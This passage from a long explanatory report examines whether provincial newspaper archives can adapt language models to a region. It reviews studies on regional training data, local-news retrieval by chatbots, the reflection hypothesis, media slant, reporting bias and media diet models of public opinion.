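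The labels also let one model serve several places. A model trained on labelled news from all four continents performed almost as well as each single-continent model on that continent's news, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This suggests that the developer could mix the province's news with labelled articles from elsewhere instead of training on the province's news alone.

A model given only the web address had the lowest perplexity, although Mukherjee and colleagues expected the full set of labels to work best. They infer that a model can identify the region from the address, which is plausible, since many addresses contain a country code. But an address also identifies the outlet, so a model can use it to predict that outlet's house style. Both would lower perplexity, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the region.

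They also left out one continent at a time to check whether labels could make up for missing text. A continent's label was of little use to a model that had seen no news from that continent. Perplexity rose both on news from the missing continent and on a test set that covered all four. The increase was similar whichever continent they removed, though usually smallest for America.

Lower perplexity does not guarantee correct answers, so Mukherjee and colleagues also created a test of 800 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each continent. Two versions of GPT-5.2 produced the questions and two people checked the facts. After further training on instructions, the labelled model answered more questions correctly than the unlabelled one. The labelled model had nearly the same overall accuracy as Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size trained on far more data.

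This is better evidence of learning than the perplexity results. The web addresses in the test questions were invented, so the model could not have scored better by recognising a real outlet. But the paper describes the country and continent labels as randomly chosen too, so the result may mean that labelled training helped the model learn more facts, rather than that it used the label to pick the right fact for a place.

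The questions also cover a narrow part of local knowledge. Mukherjee and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for "culturally relevant" facts and gave the example "Who was the president of the USA in 2016?" They warn against treating a place label as a proxy for anyone's identity or values, and their test measures neither.

### What newspapers add: evidence from Norway

None of these experiments compares news with other kinds of text. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) could make that comparison in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* because the National Library of Norway has digitised almost all books in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country. The Norwegian government wanted to know what this material was worth to AI developers, as a basis for paying authors.

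The researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, one without the books and newspapers that publishers control and one with them. Scores on nine skills totalled 414.0 without the material and 441.8 with it, a gain of 6.7 per cent. To find out which material caused the gain, the researchers further trained separate copies of the model trained without the material, each on one kind of text.

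| Further training | Norwegian Language | World Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.28 | 41.10 |
| Newspapers | 58.16 | 41.55 |
| Nonfiction books | 52.48 | 41.06 |
| Fiction books | 41.18 | 39.74 |

The Norwegian Language score covers comma placement, grammar correction and idioms. Training on newspapers raised it by almost 20 points, more than any other material the researchers tried, but had almost no effect on World Knowledge. The gain is measured against a copy of the model with no further training, so a little of it might come from extra training of any kind. But a copy trained on fiction for the same number of extra steps gained only three points, so most of the improvement probably comes from the newspapers.

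This fits the idea that language use is the easiest target. But the original model had already been trained on about 3.3 billion words from newspapers that publishers did not control. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding more news, and the model may have learned more from the first few billion words than from later ones.

The Norwegian Language score also partly reflects practice with this kind of exercise. de la Rosa and colleagues trained the model built without the publishers' material on nearly 5,000 instructions with answers, and its score rose from 38.28 to 53.53. That gain was about three-quarters of the gain from nine billion words of newspapers. Some of the examples dealt with Norwegian words and expressions, so they may also have taught the model some Norwegian. A developer who mainly wants better grammar and idiom might get more from spending a few weeks writing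 good examples than from negotiating for another archive.

The result most relevant to our developer comes from models built on Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, rather than trained from scratch. When de la Rosa and colleagues added the publishers' books and newspapers, the total score rose only from 480.3 to 483.0, and the scores for Norwegian Language and World Knowledge fell slightly. The researchers suggest that extra text may bring diminishing returns, or that Mistral's original training data may already have included similar material. If the second explanation is right, a small province's newspapers may help more, because they are less likely to have been in a model's original training data.

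### What newspapers add: evidence from Sweden

Borggren and colleagues also started from existing models but found much larger gains in knowledge. They first tested a model with three billion weights on six newsroom tasks: writing headlines, opening paragraphs and summaries, classifying topics, picking out the main people and places, and answering quiz questions. Training only on their 14.6 million Swedish articles lowered the model's average score from 39.73 to 36.98.

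That average hides large changes in opposite directions. The quiz score rose from 51.07 to 60.30, while topic classification fell from 70.39 to 52.49. On SwedishFacts, a separate set of questions about Sweden, the score almost doubled, from 15.81 to 31.25. The model learned facts from the news but got worse at other tasks, which is consistent with catastrophic forgetting. Adding code, English and general Swedish text to the training data raised the average to 41.48.

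The researchers then trained a model with eight billion weights on that mixture in two ways. One adjusted all the weights. The other, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), left the original weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of additional ones. On the individual tests in the table, 0 means no better than guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

| Test | Before | After training all weights | After LoRA |
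|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 60.12 | 68.86 | 71.36 |
| SwedishFacts | 20.62 | 40.82 | 42.24 |
| Judging whether Swedish sentences are acceptable | 51.70 | 39.61 | 59.85 |
| General knowledge, translated into Swedish | 58.10 | 30.62 | 53.34 |
| Common sense, translated into Swedish | 43.68 | 17.66 | 36.82 |
| Average of seven general Swedish tests | 58.73 | 45.86 | 57.39 |

Because each question had four options, the quiz result with LoRA corresponds to a rise from about 70 to 78 per cent correct. The model also became better at judging Swedish sentences, which is evidence about language use, and lost little on average. Training all the weights taught it nearly as many Swedish facts but harmed its performance elsewhere far more. For a developer with one provincial archive, the training method may matter as much as the choice of newspapers.

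With LoRA, the clear losses were on translated tests and tests generated by a language model. Borggren and colleagues point out that translated tests can carry the biases of their source culture, so a lower score need not mean that the model is worse for Swedes. Such biases cannot explain all the losses, because training all the weights also made the model much worse at judging sentences in a test originally written in Swedish.

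News may not account for all of the gains, because the mixture also included general Swedish text, such as Swedish Wikipedia. For the smaller model, adding this text to otherwise similar mixtures raised the quiz score by 0.8 to 1.3 points, while news alone raised it by more than nine. The general text therefore explains only a small part of the improvement at that size. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for the larger model.

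The Swedish models learned many facts from newspapers and the Norwegian model learned few, and one likely reason is that the tests differ. SwedishFacts covers only Sweden, while the Norwegian score combines a broadcaster's quizzes with more general questions. The Swedish results fit this explanation, since the models improved on questions about Sweden but got worse on translated general-knowledge questions. Training on news probably improves a model's knowledge of the place covered more readily than its general knowledge.

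However, SwedishFacts covers a whole country, and neither project tested what models had learned about any particular county or town. Ordinary data cleaning can remove much of a newspaper's information at that level. Borggren and colleagues discarded public records, birthday greetings, wedding announcements and obituaries. They also removed automatically written reports on property sales and local sport, along with articles in Arabic, English and Russian for particular groups of readers. These decisions were sensible for a publisher that wanted good journalistic prose, but a developer who wants a model to answer questions about the province should probably keep some of this material, at least for retrieval. A funeral notice, for example, may be the only place where the newspaper prints how soon after a death the burial took place.

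### Why tests built from news are partly circular

Most of these experiments used news both to train the model and to test it, so a high score shows that the model fits the news, but not necessarily the region.

The problem is clearest for perplexity. If the developer trains a model on the province's main daily and tests it on other articles from the same daily, the score can improve because the model has learned how that paper begins its court reports. The same improvement would occur with a paper that had no connection to the province.

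Tests of writing have the same weakness. For five of their six newsroom tasks, Borggren and colleagues used test articles from the publisher's own archive that they had kept out of training. They scored a headline by how many short sequences of characters and words it shared with the one the newspaper had printed. A model can do better on this test by writing more like the publisher's editors. A publisher wants that, but residents of the region may not write or talk like those editors.

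Factual questions are less circular, because whether an answer is correct does not depend on who published it. A model that names the right licence office has learned a true fact about the province. The SwedishFacts result is the strongest evidence here that news can supply local knowledge, because its questions are factual and did not come from the publisher's articles.

The choice of questions can still be circular. Mukherjee and colleagues asked for facts likely to have appeared in the news during the years their training articles covered. This test leaves out what residents know but reporters never write about, such as which ford floods first in spring or which clerk at the licence office can help.

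Suppose, for example, that news covers 40 per cent of what residents know about a province, and that the adapted model correctly answers 80 per cent of questions about that part and 20 per cent of questions about the rest. The model would score 80 per cent on a test built from news, but only 44 per cent (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20) on a test of everything residents know.

The developer can reduce the problem by asking residents to write questions without looking at a newspaper, and by testing the model on non-news writing from the province, such as letters or club minutes. Neither step requires a large dataset. Fifty questions from residents might reveal a gap that thousands of questions based on news would miss.

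### Whether retrieval finds local news

Retrieval depends more on whether the search finds the right article than on what the model has learned. Evidence from Latin America suggests that open-web searches often return foreign coverage instead of local news.

*Web search in Latin America*, published in November 2026, compared three search engines with four language models that could search the web. The researchers selected 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine countries and generated a question about each. The events were too recent for the models to have learned about them in training. The researchers varied the language of the question and the apparent location of the user, and sent 49,207 requests.

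When a user inside a country asked in the local language, an average of 41.3 per cent of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for language models, ranging from about 38 per cent for GPT-4o-mini (3.6 percentage points lower) to about 30 per cent for Perplexity's Sonar (11.6 points lower). Countries with more registered web domains tended to have a higher domestic share, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above half.

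These models were already old when the study appeared, so the exact gaps may have changed. The study also counted sources without checking the answers, and a foreign newspaper can report a local event correctly. The figures are probably optimistic for a province, though, because the study counted any outlet in the country as domestic. A newspaper in the capital counted as much as one in the town where the event took place.

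In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on regional news. Over two weeks in February 2026, they wrote a total of 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day reporting by six BBC regional services. The chatbots answered 89 to 91 per cent of the questions correctly for five services, but only 79 per cent for the Hindi one.

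Although the chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering Hindi questions. In one case, the BBC's Hindi article reported that Indian sailors made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant seafarers, but the chatbots answered from English sources, which gave 10 to 12 per cent.

Across all six services, more than 70 per cent of the errors arose because the search found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. These failures often involved very local matters, such as village incidents and details of local administration. When a chatbot found the right source, it nearly always answered correctly. Suzgun and colleagues consider the BBC a favourable case because search engines index it well, and a small provincial paper would probably be harder to find.

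Searching only the province's archive avoids much of this. It also excludes state-controlled media from elsewhere, which an open web search may return (see "When governments or owners decide what is printed"). The search must still find the right article among many about the same office or school, and the archive must contain an answer.

Residents will also ask questions that contain mistakes. When Suzgun and colleagues changed small facts in their questions, the chatbots' accuracy fell from between 88 and 96 per cent to between 19 and 70 per cent. If somebody asks why the council closed the primary school in May, when it closed the library, the model needs to find the article about the library and point out the error. The developer should include questions like this in any test of the archive, because a model that finds many articles about the school may invent a reason for its closure.

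## Whether local news reflects the people it serves

A search can find the article about the library's closure only because an editor thought it was worth covering. Editors choose which events in the province to report, and they fill the remaining space with text from elsewhere. Before relying on an archive, the developer needs to know how much of it concerns the province (the place premise) and whether that part resembles what residents say, know and believe (the reflection premise).

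### How much of a local outlet's content is local

A provincial paper has good reasons to print material that isn't local. Running an agency report on the national budget costs less than sending a reporter to a village meeting, and readers want to know about the budget.

Microsoft ran into this problem when it tried to show local stories to users of its news service. *What's happening in your neighborhood?* (Shah, He and colleagues, 2023) counted an article as local if it affected people in a particular neighbourhood, city, county or state. The starting labels came from simple rules about place names and the publisher's affiliation, an approach similar to treating everything from a provincial publisher as provincial when adapting a model. Human reviewers who checked a sample of 2,673 articles agreed with only 47 per cent of the "local" labels, and the rules had missed 46 per cent of the articles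 that the reviewers considered local.

Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. One article mentioned Irvine, California, but was about an electric bicycle of interest to buyers far beyond the city. Another came from a small Australian town where physicists had opened a laboratory to study dark matter. The opposite mistake occurred with a story about the dress code at "SPD", which named no place because people in Seattle know SPD is their police department.

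Shah and colleagues also tried to identify local publishers from readers' clicks. They called a publisher strongly local if fewer than five cities each produced more than three-quarters as many clicks as its top city. They relabelled everything from these publishers as local, and used a classifier to correct the labels on articles in languages other than English. This raised the share of local articles labelled as local from 54 to 75 per cent, but half of the articles with that label still weren't local.

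These figures combine many kinds of publisher, so they do not show the share of local content in a typical provincial daily. They do suggest that a publisher's location is a poor guide to which place an article covers. If half of the province's archive were national or foreign news, the developer would have about 250 million tokens on the province instead of 500 million.

A developer can filter the archive for local articles. In a test on English articles, Shah and colleagues' final classifier found 76 per cent of the local ones, and 88 per cent of the articles it marked as local were local. In Japanese it found only 12 per cent of the local articles. A cruder method, which works in any language, is to compare the archive with newspapers from other provinces and drop anything that appears in both nearly word for word. This catches agency copy and stories from sister papers.

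The culture pages need the same check, because a critic in a provincial capital may spend most of the year reviewing foreign films. Lauronen and Purhonen (2018), in *Cultural globalization on the printed page*, measured the balance of national and global culture in quality European newspapers between 1960 and 2010 by recording where the works discussed came from. A developer could do the same with a few hundred reviews in an afternoon or two.

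### The reflection hypothesis and its rival

If the developer removes the agency copy, the remaining articles are about the province, but they may still represent its people poorly.

Sociologists of culture call the mirror route the "reflection hypothesis", which covers books and films as well as newspapers. It predicts that where people's values differ, their texts will differ in the same direction. Its main rival is the influence route, particularly Gerbner's cultivation theory.

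The two theories differ over whether audiences come to resemble the media or the media come to resemble their audiences. Gerbner and colleagues expected heavy television viewing to make the outlooks of different groups more similar, an effect they called mainstreaming. If residents of the province mostly watch national television, cultivation theory implies that they will become more like the rest of the country, whatever the provincial paper prints. The reflection hypothesis implies that the paper should then change to match its readers.

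Psychologists can test the influence of media directly with experiments, as in the cultural snapshots method described by Weisbuch et al. (2017). Researchers collect samples of what people commonly see, such as television clips, social media posts or pictures of public places, and use content analysis to measure a pattern in them. They then vary that pattern in an experiment, which can show whether it changes people who see it. It is much harder to find out whether local coverage has already changed people in a province, and the answer depends on who follows the coverage (see "Media consumption as a guide to what people think").

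Some media scholars treat newspapers as a place where people argue about their culture. *Smarter, better, faster, kinder* (Litherland, 2025) describes tabloid articles about popular culture as expressions of anxiety that also draw in police, courts, researchers and government. On this view, a provincial paper's campaign against rowdy stag parties is good evidence that somebody objects to them, but weak evidence that most residents do.

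### What cultural products reveal about societies

The widest evidence that media reflect the people they serve comes from psychology. *Measuring Culture Outside the Head* (Morling and Lamoreaux, 2008) is a meta-analysis, pooling the results of earlier studies that compared "cultural products" (tangible, public representations of culture, such as advertising and popular texts) from different societies. It covers individualism (an emphasis on personal goals and independence) and collectivism (an emphasis on the family or group).

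Cultural products from Western societies, mostly the United States, were more individualistic and less collectivistic than those from Korea, Japan, China and Mexico. These differences were larger than the ones an earlier meta-analysis found in questionnaires where people described themselves.

Advertising shows how such a match could arise. *Culture and Business*, a review of research on culture in marketplaces and workplaces, reports that American advertisements tended to stress personal success and preference, while Korean ones stressed family and harmony. Each audience also found its own country's kind of appeal more persuasive. An advertiser who ignored local values would therefore lose sales, so advertisers have a reason to reflect those values.

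It is less clear why products differ more than questionnaire answers. One explanation is that questionnaires hide real differences. *Cultural framing of giftedness in recent US fictional texts* lists reference group effects, in which people judge themselves against those around them, among the problems of surveys. A woman who visits her parents twice a week may call herself only moderately devoted to family if her neighbours visit theirs every day. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic*, a 2024 study of Chinese farms, avoided self-report scales because meta-analyses had found that they fail to detect differences in collectivism between East and West that behavioural measures reliably find.

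If that is the whole explanation, texts may be a better guide to some values than surveys. Models are usually tested against people's descriptions of themselves, so a model that had learned the province's values correctly could then score badly.

But products may also exaggerate. Advertisers sell ideals, and an advertisement with three generations around a table may represent a family dinner that few viewers have. Also, an effect size usually expresses the gap between two groups relative to the variation within them, so it can be larger for products than for people only because the products vary less within each group. Suppose two countries differ by one point on a collectivism scale, whether the researcher scores people or advertisements. If the standard deviation within each country is 2 for people and 1 for advertisements, the effect size is 0.5 for people and 1.0 for advertisements.

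Media content does not always reflect local culture, either. *Determinants of visual forms used in print advertising* (2009) compared 632 magazine advertisements from Korea and the United States and found that culture had little effect on their visual form.

The bigger difficulty for the developer is that news was only part of the material. Much of Morling and Lamoreaux's reference list consists of advertising studies. *Are societies becoming more self-centric?*, a 2026 study of popular music, describes the products studied in this research as books, press coverage and advertisements. So the pooled difference is not a finding about newspapers, and certainly not about two provinces of the same country. An editor covering a council meeting is under much less pressure than an advertiser to please the reader with every sentence.

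### How far newspapers follow their readers' politics

Gentzkow and Shapiro studied news itself, in hundreds of local markets within one country. The 2010 version of their paper, *What Drives Media Slant?*, is still the best evidence that local news mirrors its audience, so how they got their figure of 20 per cent matters.

They began with the speeches that members of the US Congress made in 2005, and picked the 1,000 phrases whose use differed most between the parties. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, for example, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. For each phrase *p*, the researchers then estimated how its share of a politician's phrases, *f*, rises or falls with *y*, the share of the vote that George W. Bush had won in that politician's district or state:

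$$f_{p} = a_p + b_p\,y$$

A newspaper has no district, but it does have phrase counts. The researchers could therefore run the calculation backwards and find the value of *y* that best fits a newspaper *n*:

$$\hat{y}_n = \frac{\sum_p b_p\,(f_{pn} - a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}$$

The result is an estimate of how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. The average was about 47 per cent.

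Gentzkow and Shapiro calculated the index for 429 daily newspapers and compared it with Bush's vote in each paper's home market. They excluded Associated Press reports and, where they could, opinion pieces. Newspapers in more Republican markets used more Republican language. Readers' politics explained just under 19 per cent of the variation in the index, and 22 per cent of the variation within states. The owner's identity explained about 4 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero (see "When governments or owners decide what is printed").

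Readers' politics accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in the newspaper index, and much of the rest is probably noise. When the researchers applied the index to members of Congress, whose districts' votes they knew, it had a correlation of 0.61 with those votes. Squaring that gives 37 per cent real variation and 63 per cent noise. If the newspaper index is equally noisy, and the noise is unrelated to readers' politics, then readers' politics accounts for 19 of the 37 per cent that is real, or about half.

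Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether the newspapers had made their readers Republican. They predicted each market's politics from how often its residents went to church between 1972 and 1998, which a newspaper's choice of phrases is unlikely to have caused. The relationship between politics and slant was about as strong as before. Slant could still influence some readers, but such influence explains little of the difference between markets.

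The most likely reason local papers match their readers' politics is that it makes them more money. Within the same market, right-leaning papers sold better in Republican postcodes, and left-leaning papers sold worse there. The researchers estimated that an average paper would lose about 18 per cent of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from the slant its readers preferred.

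They found less support for the idea that newspapers match their readers because local people write them. Stories from newspapers' Washington bureaus also followed the politics of the home market, even though the reporters lived in Washington. Reporters and editors were also more likely than other professionals to live outside the state where they were born. This matters to a developer who wants the province's vocabulary, because an editor can match readers' politics while using words the readers don't use.

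This is evidence that local news reflects the people it serves, but the match is loose. In a market where Bush's vote was 10 points higher, the newspaper's index was only about 1.5 points higher, so political differences between newspapers were roughly a seventh the size of those between their markets. Using the index to estimate local opinion would therefore make American cities seem to disagree much less than they do.

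Even the ranking is unreliable for a single pair of papers. The index has a standard deviation of about 4 points. If errors are normally distributed, this means a paper in a market 10 points more Republican than another would have the higher index only about six times in ten, compared with about seven in ten if the measure had no noise. A pattern that is unmistakable across 429 newspapers can therefore be of little help to someone with only one or even five newspapers.

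The study also concerns partisan politics. Readers may notice a newspaper's political wording and cancel, but they are unlikely to cancel because it never mentions who should attend a funeral. The data come from 2005, when the researchers could treat most American dailies as profitable local monopolies. A newspaper that depends on a public subsidy or a rich patron has less to lose by offending its readers.

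### What editors choose to report

One reason to doubt that local news reflects the people it serves is the way events are selected for coverage. In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed factors that make an event more likely to become news, including unexpectedness, negativity and the involvement of elite people. The British journalism scholars Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill later revised the list by studying British newspapers. They kept surprise and bad news, and added conflict in their most recent version.

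If forty farmers attend a public meeting about the reservoir, and three shout at the engineer while the other thirty-seven think the scheme is tolerable, the news report will lead with the shouting. Even if every quotation is exact, a model trained on a hundred such reports will still portray the province as full of furious farmers, an example of the distortion error in the earlier arithmetic.

These lists of news values came from foreign reporting and the national press, whereas a provincial weekly prints school prizes, golden weddings and vegetable show results. Harcup and O'Neill also include good news among their values. The bias towards conflict is therefore likely to be weaker in small papers than in the ones researchers have studied most. A developer should check this, and sorting 200 randomly chosen local articles into conflict, misfortune and everything else would give a reasonable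 estimate.

A newspaper's choice of stories is also some evidence of what local people value. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) suggests that people are more likely to report what they value, even when it is unsurprising. Accounts of a forest fire, for example, give the number of homes lost but rarely the number of chipmunks. If the province's papers report every threat to a particular breed of sheep, the sheep probably matter to somebody there, though the coverage would be a poor guide to how often sheep die.

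### What nobody writes down

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" nearly five times as often as "hugged", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

For accidents, they could compare the text with official figures. The United States had about 4.3 million car crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, counting any event that damaged a plane. Phrases for a car crash or accident appeared 1.7 million times in the web text, and phrases for a plane crash or accident about 600,000 times. That is 0.4 mentions for each car crash and almost 7,300 for each plane crash. These ratios are rough because the web text also covers other years and countries, but no reasonable correction would close a gap that large.

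Cyc, an earlier computer system and hand-built store of common knowledge, once concluded that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that time. A language model whose training data covers only the funerals of mayors and footballers could similarly treat those funerals as typical.

Local news omits familiar customs partly for the same reason people do in conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they don't usually mention that a man has two legs. People may not even notice what they leave out. Oyserman (2023) argues that when events unfold as a culture leads people to expect, they sense that all is well and save their attention for the unexpected. A reporter who grew up in a region may therefore be unable to list its customs, let alone think of printing them.

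By Grice's rule, writers explain less the more they already share with their readers. A national magazine covering a wedding in the province would have to describe the customs, while the local paper can skip them, just as Seattle's news sites can write "SPD". Local news is attractive as a proxy because it addresses residents, but that also makes it less explicit about what they have in common.

Suppose that at weddings in the province no guest leaves before the oldest one does. There are 1,000 weddings in a year, and guests keep the custom at 950 of them. The local papers mention who left when in ten reports. Two are features about large, happy weddings. The other eight are about quarrels, some of which reached the courts, that began when somebody left early. Let *q* be the share of weddings at which guests keep the custom, *r* the chance that a paper mentions the custom when they keep it,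 and *s* the chance that it does so when they break it. The share of reports in which guests keep the custom is

$$\frac{qr}{qr + (1-q)s} = \frac{0.95 \times \frac{2}{950}}{0.95 \times \frac{2}{950} + 0.05 \times \frac{8}{50}} = 20\%$$

Guests actually keep the custom at 95 per cent of weddings. Counting reports gives a figure of 20 per cent, which is 75 points too low. A larger archive won't reduce this error, because ten years of papers would contain about 100 such reports and 80 of them would still describe a broken custom.

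Yet the eight reports about quarrels contain the rule. If a court report explains that a fight began when two cousins left before the groom's grandmother, a reader can work out that leaving early gives offence. Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for this kind of sentence. Someone who writes that a glass fell but didn't break expects dropped glasses to break, and "both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two. Gordon and Schubert used similar patterns to estimate how often people do ordinary things, such as sleeping or getting married. For instance, a complaint about not having slept for days implies that people normally sleep at least once a day.

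A language model trains on whole sentences, so it could in principle learn expectations of this sort along with the misleading frequencies. How well it does so is an experimental question (see "Values and norms: what happens when models are trained on regional text"). But the wording provides limited information. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a mention of a blue pencil implies only that pencils are not always blue. Likewise, the cousins' quarrel shows only that somebody took offence, and the reader has to guess whether the whole province would have. A custom that everybody keeps leaves no quarrels to report, so the most widely shared norms may be the hardest to find in the archive.

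### Obituaries, letters, advice columns and listings

An editor could fairly reply that newspapers also print features, obituaries, readers' letters, advice columns and event notices. These describe everyday life far more often than court reports do.

Each kind of item is selected differently. Obituaries praise the dead, so they are much better evidence of what residents admire than of how they live. Advice columns print questions that people are unsure about. A letter asking whether to invite a divorced uncle and his new wife to a christening suggests that the local norm is changing or in dispute, because people rarely ask about rules that everyone knows. Letters to the editor come from people who like writing to newspapers, and the editor then chooses which to print (see "Dominant voices and stereotypes"). Event listings probably involve the least judgement, because a small paper may print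 nearly every notice it receives. They are a decent record of which festivals, markets and dances the province holds, and when.

Short notices can also reveal customs that the writer never meant to explain. When a family writes "family flowers only" in a death notice, they assume that friends would otherwise send flowers. If a family writes that all are welcome at the house after the burial, some other families presumably invite only relatives. A developer might learn more about funerals from thousands of such notices than from every feature on the subject.

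The evidence for choosing these sections is indirect. Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary by genre, and even between newspapers, but they did not measure it section by section. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that language differs between parts of a newspaper. In a check of seven partisan phrases, opinion pieces supplied 51 per cent of the uses of "death tax" but only 12 per cent of the uses of "global war on terrorism". Neither study shows that obituaries or listings reflect residents' values more closely than news reports do.

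Local advertising may be the best-supported choice of training text, though few developers would choose it. Much of the research on cultural products concerns advertising, and newspapers are full of it, but a clean archive of articles normally leaves it out. Family notices can be left out too, as they were in the Swedish project. A developer interested in customs might do better to keep the notices and local advertisements in a separate collection, train one copy of the model on them and another on an equal amount of news, and ask residents which copy gives more sensible advice about a wedding.

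## Media consumption as a guide to what people think

Even a newspaper that reflects its province badly could predict what residents think, if they read it and it shapes their opinions. Chu and colleagues tested this idea in 2023 with media diet models, using national American news and a language model that was already several years old. Nobody appears to have run the same test on local outlets.

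### How a media diet model answers a survey question

The researchers made separate copies of BERT for four outlets: CNN, Fox News, *The New York Times* and NPR, a public radio network. They adapted each copy to one week of an outlet's online coronavirus coverage, which averaged 384 articles. They trained only a small set of additional weights, as with LoRA in the Swedish project.

BERT only predicts hidden words, so the researchers rewrote each survey question by hand as a sentence with a gap. For example, a question about lockdowns became a statement that closing most businesses was "___" to deal with the outbreak. They then checked how probable BERT rated "necessary" and "unnecessary" as the missing word. Before it was trained on any news about the pandemic, BERT gave "necessary" a probability of 0.188.

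A raw probability like this depends partly on how common a word is. To isolate what the news had added, the researchers divided the adapted model's probability for an answer *w* by the original model's:

$$s(w) = \frac{P_{\text{adapted}}(w)}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

If a week of articles raised the probability of "necessary" from 0.188 to 0.282, the score would be 1.5. A score below 1 would mean the coverage had made the word less likely.

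One problem remained. An article that supports lockdowns may call them "required" or "compulsory", and these words compete with "necessary" for the same gap. The researchers therefore added up the adapted model's probabilities for the answer and its synonyms, a step they call synonym grouping:

$$s(w) = \frac{\sum_{w' \in \{w\} \cup \text{syn}(w)} P_{\text{adapted}}(w')}{P_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

As written, this formula favours words with several likely synonyms. It counts synonyms in the numerator but not in the denominator, so these words score well above 1 even if the news has had no effect.

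### Predicting attitudes to COVID-19

Chu and colleagues compared the scores with four surveys that the polling organisation Pew ran between March and June 2020, each of more than 12,000 American adults. Pew had asked respondents for their main news source, so the researchers could calculate what share of Fox's audience, for instance, had chosen each answer. With 32 questions, two answers to each and four audiences, they had 256 shares to predict.

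| Method | Correlation with survey shares | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BERT adapted to the news, with synonym grouping | 0.458 | 0.350 to 0.553 |
| BERT without any news | 0.274 | 0.151 to 0.388 |
| N-gram model adapted to the news | 0.237 | 0.113 to 0.354 |
| BERT adapted to the news, without synonym grouping | 0.190 | 0.063 to 0.310 |

An n-gram model predicts each word by counting which words have followed the previous few (here, two). Even with the news, the n-gram model did no better than BERT did without it. Synonym grouping mattered at least as much as the choice of model, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers turned probabilities into scores.

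The correlation persisted under several changes. It was 0.500 when the researchers replaced words in the prompts with near-synonyms, and 0.406 when they translated the prompts into another language and back. Models trained on television or radio transcripts did about as well as those trained on web articles. The web model for *The New York Times* reached 0.541 and the one for Fox 0.384, which makes sense because 59 per cent of the *Times* audience got their news mainly from the web, compared with 22 per cent of Fox's. But the intervals for the two correlations overlap a lot.

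A correlation of 0.458 is moderate. Squaring it gives the share of variation in the survey shares that the score explains, 21 per cent. The researchers' own regression on the score explains 27 per cent, so about three-quarters of the variation is unexplained in either case.

### Differences between questions and differences between audiences

Much of the correlation may come from predicting what Americans in general thought. Unadapted BERT was not trained on any of the outlets' coverage, so it gives an answer the same score for every audience. It still reached a correlation of 0.274, and it can only have done so by giving higher scores to answers that were popular with all audiences. The adapted models probably gained some of their accuracy in the same way.

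This matters because a developer wants to know how the province differs from other places. The adapted models did pick up at least one difference between audiences. Fox's model gave more weight than CNN's to the view that the virus was a minor threat, and more of the closest matching sentences in Fox's coverage played down the danger. But the researchers didn't report how well the scores tracked differences between audiences on the same question, which the developer would need to know.

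To check whether the scores merely reflected who watches Fox and who listens to NPR, they added each audience's age, education, race and sex to the regression. None of these was a significant predictor, but this is weak evidence. Most of the questions had two opposing answers whose shares add up to nearly 100 per cent, so the average share is about 50 per cent whether an audience splits 80 to 20 or 60 to 40. An audience's age is the same number for both answers, so in this regression it can hardly predict the shares, even if age determines what everyone thinks. A fairer test would let age raise one answer's share and lower the other's.

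A more useful finding is that the score predicted opinion better for audiences in which a higher proportion said they were following coronavirus news very closely. Adding this proportion and the demographic variables to the regression raised the share of variation explained (R²) from 0.266 to 0.333. Part of that rise is due to chance, because the larger regression has 16 variables instead of one. Correcting for this leaves a rise from about 0.26 to 0.29.

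According to the published coefficients, the score has no predictive value once the share of close followers falls to about 39 per cent, though that figure is very imprecise.

### Predicting views of the economy

In the second study, Chu and colleagues tested whether the method works on less dramatic subjects. They used 24 months of University of Michigan consumer confidence surveys from 2019 and 2020, which repeated the same 22 questions every month. They adapted BERT to each month's economic and financial news, then used it to predict the answers people gave a month later.

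The Michigan surveys did not record what people read or watched, so the researchers had to guess by matching respondents to people of the same age, gender, region and education in Pew's surveys. They assigned an outlet to a group if at least half of the matching Pew respondents used it, so up to half of a group might never have seen the coverage that was meant to explain their answers. Because the researchers inferred each group's media diet from its demographics, the study also can't separate the effect of news from the effect of traits such as age.

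Over all questions the correlation was only 0.104. It varied a great deal with the kind of question:

| Subject of the question | Looking back | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The country or wider economy | 0.376 | 0.264 |
| The respondent's own situation | −0.265 | 0.129 |

(The paper prints the figure for people's own past without a minus sign, but its confidence interval runs from −0.380 to −0.141.)

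The pattern is plausible because most people can't observe national business conditions directly and rely on the news, but they don't need it to know whether they are better off than five years ago. On questions about people's own past, the models did worse than guessing because they tended to favour the less popular answers.

For the province, this suggests that coverage would be a better guide to what residents think of the regional economy than to how they feel about their own jobs. For the reservoir, coverage could be a better guide to some residents' views than to others'. A resident of the provincial capital knows about it only from the paper, while a farmer whose field will be flooded has other sources of information.

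### Audiences choose their outlets

People tend to pick outlets that already suit their views, which researchers call selective exposure. Suppose a provincial daily campaigns against a proposed reservoir. Residents who want the reservoir cancel their subscriptions, and some who oppose it subscribe. A media diet model would then correctly predict that readers oppose it, even though the paper might not have changed anyone's mind.

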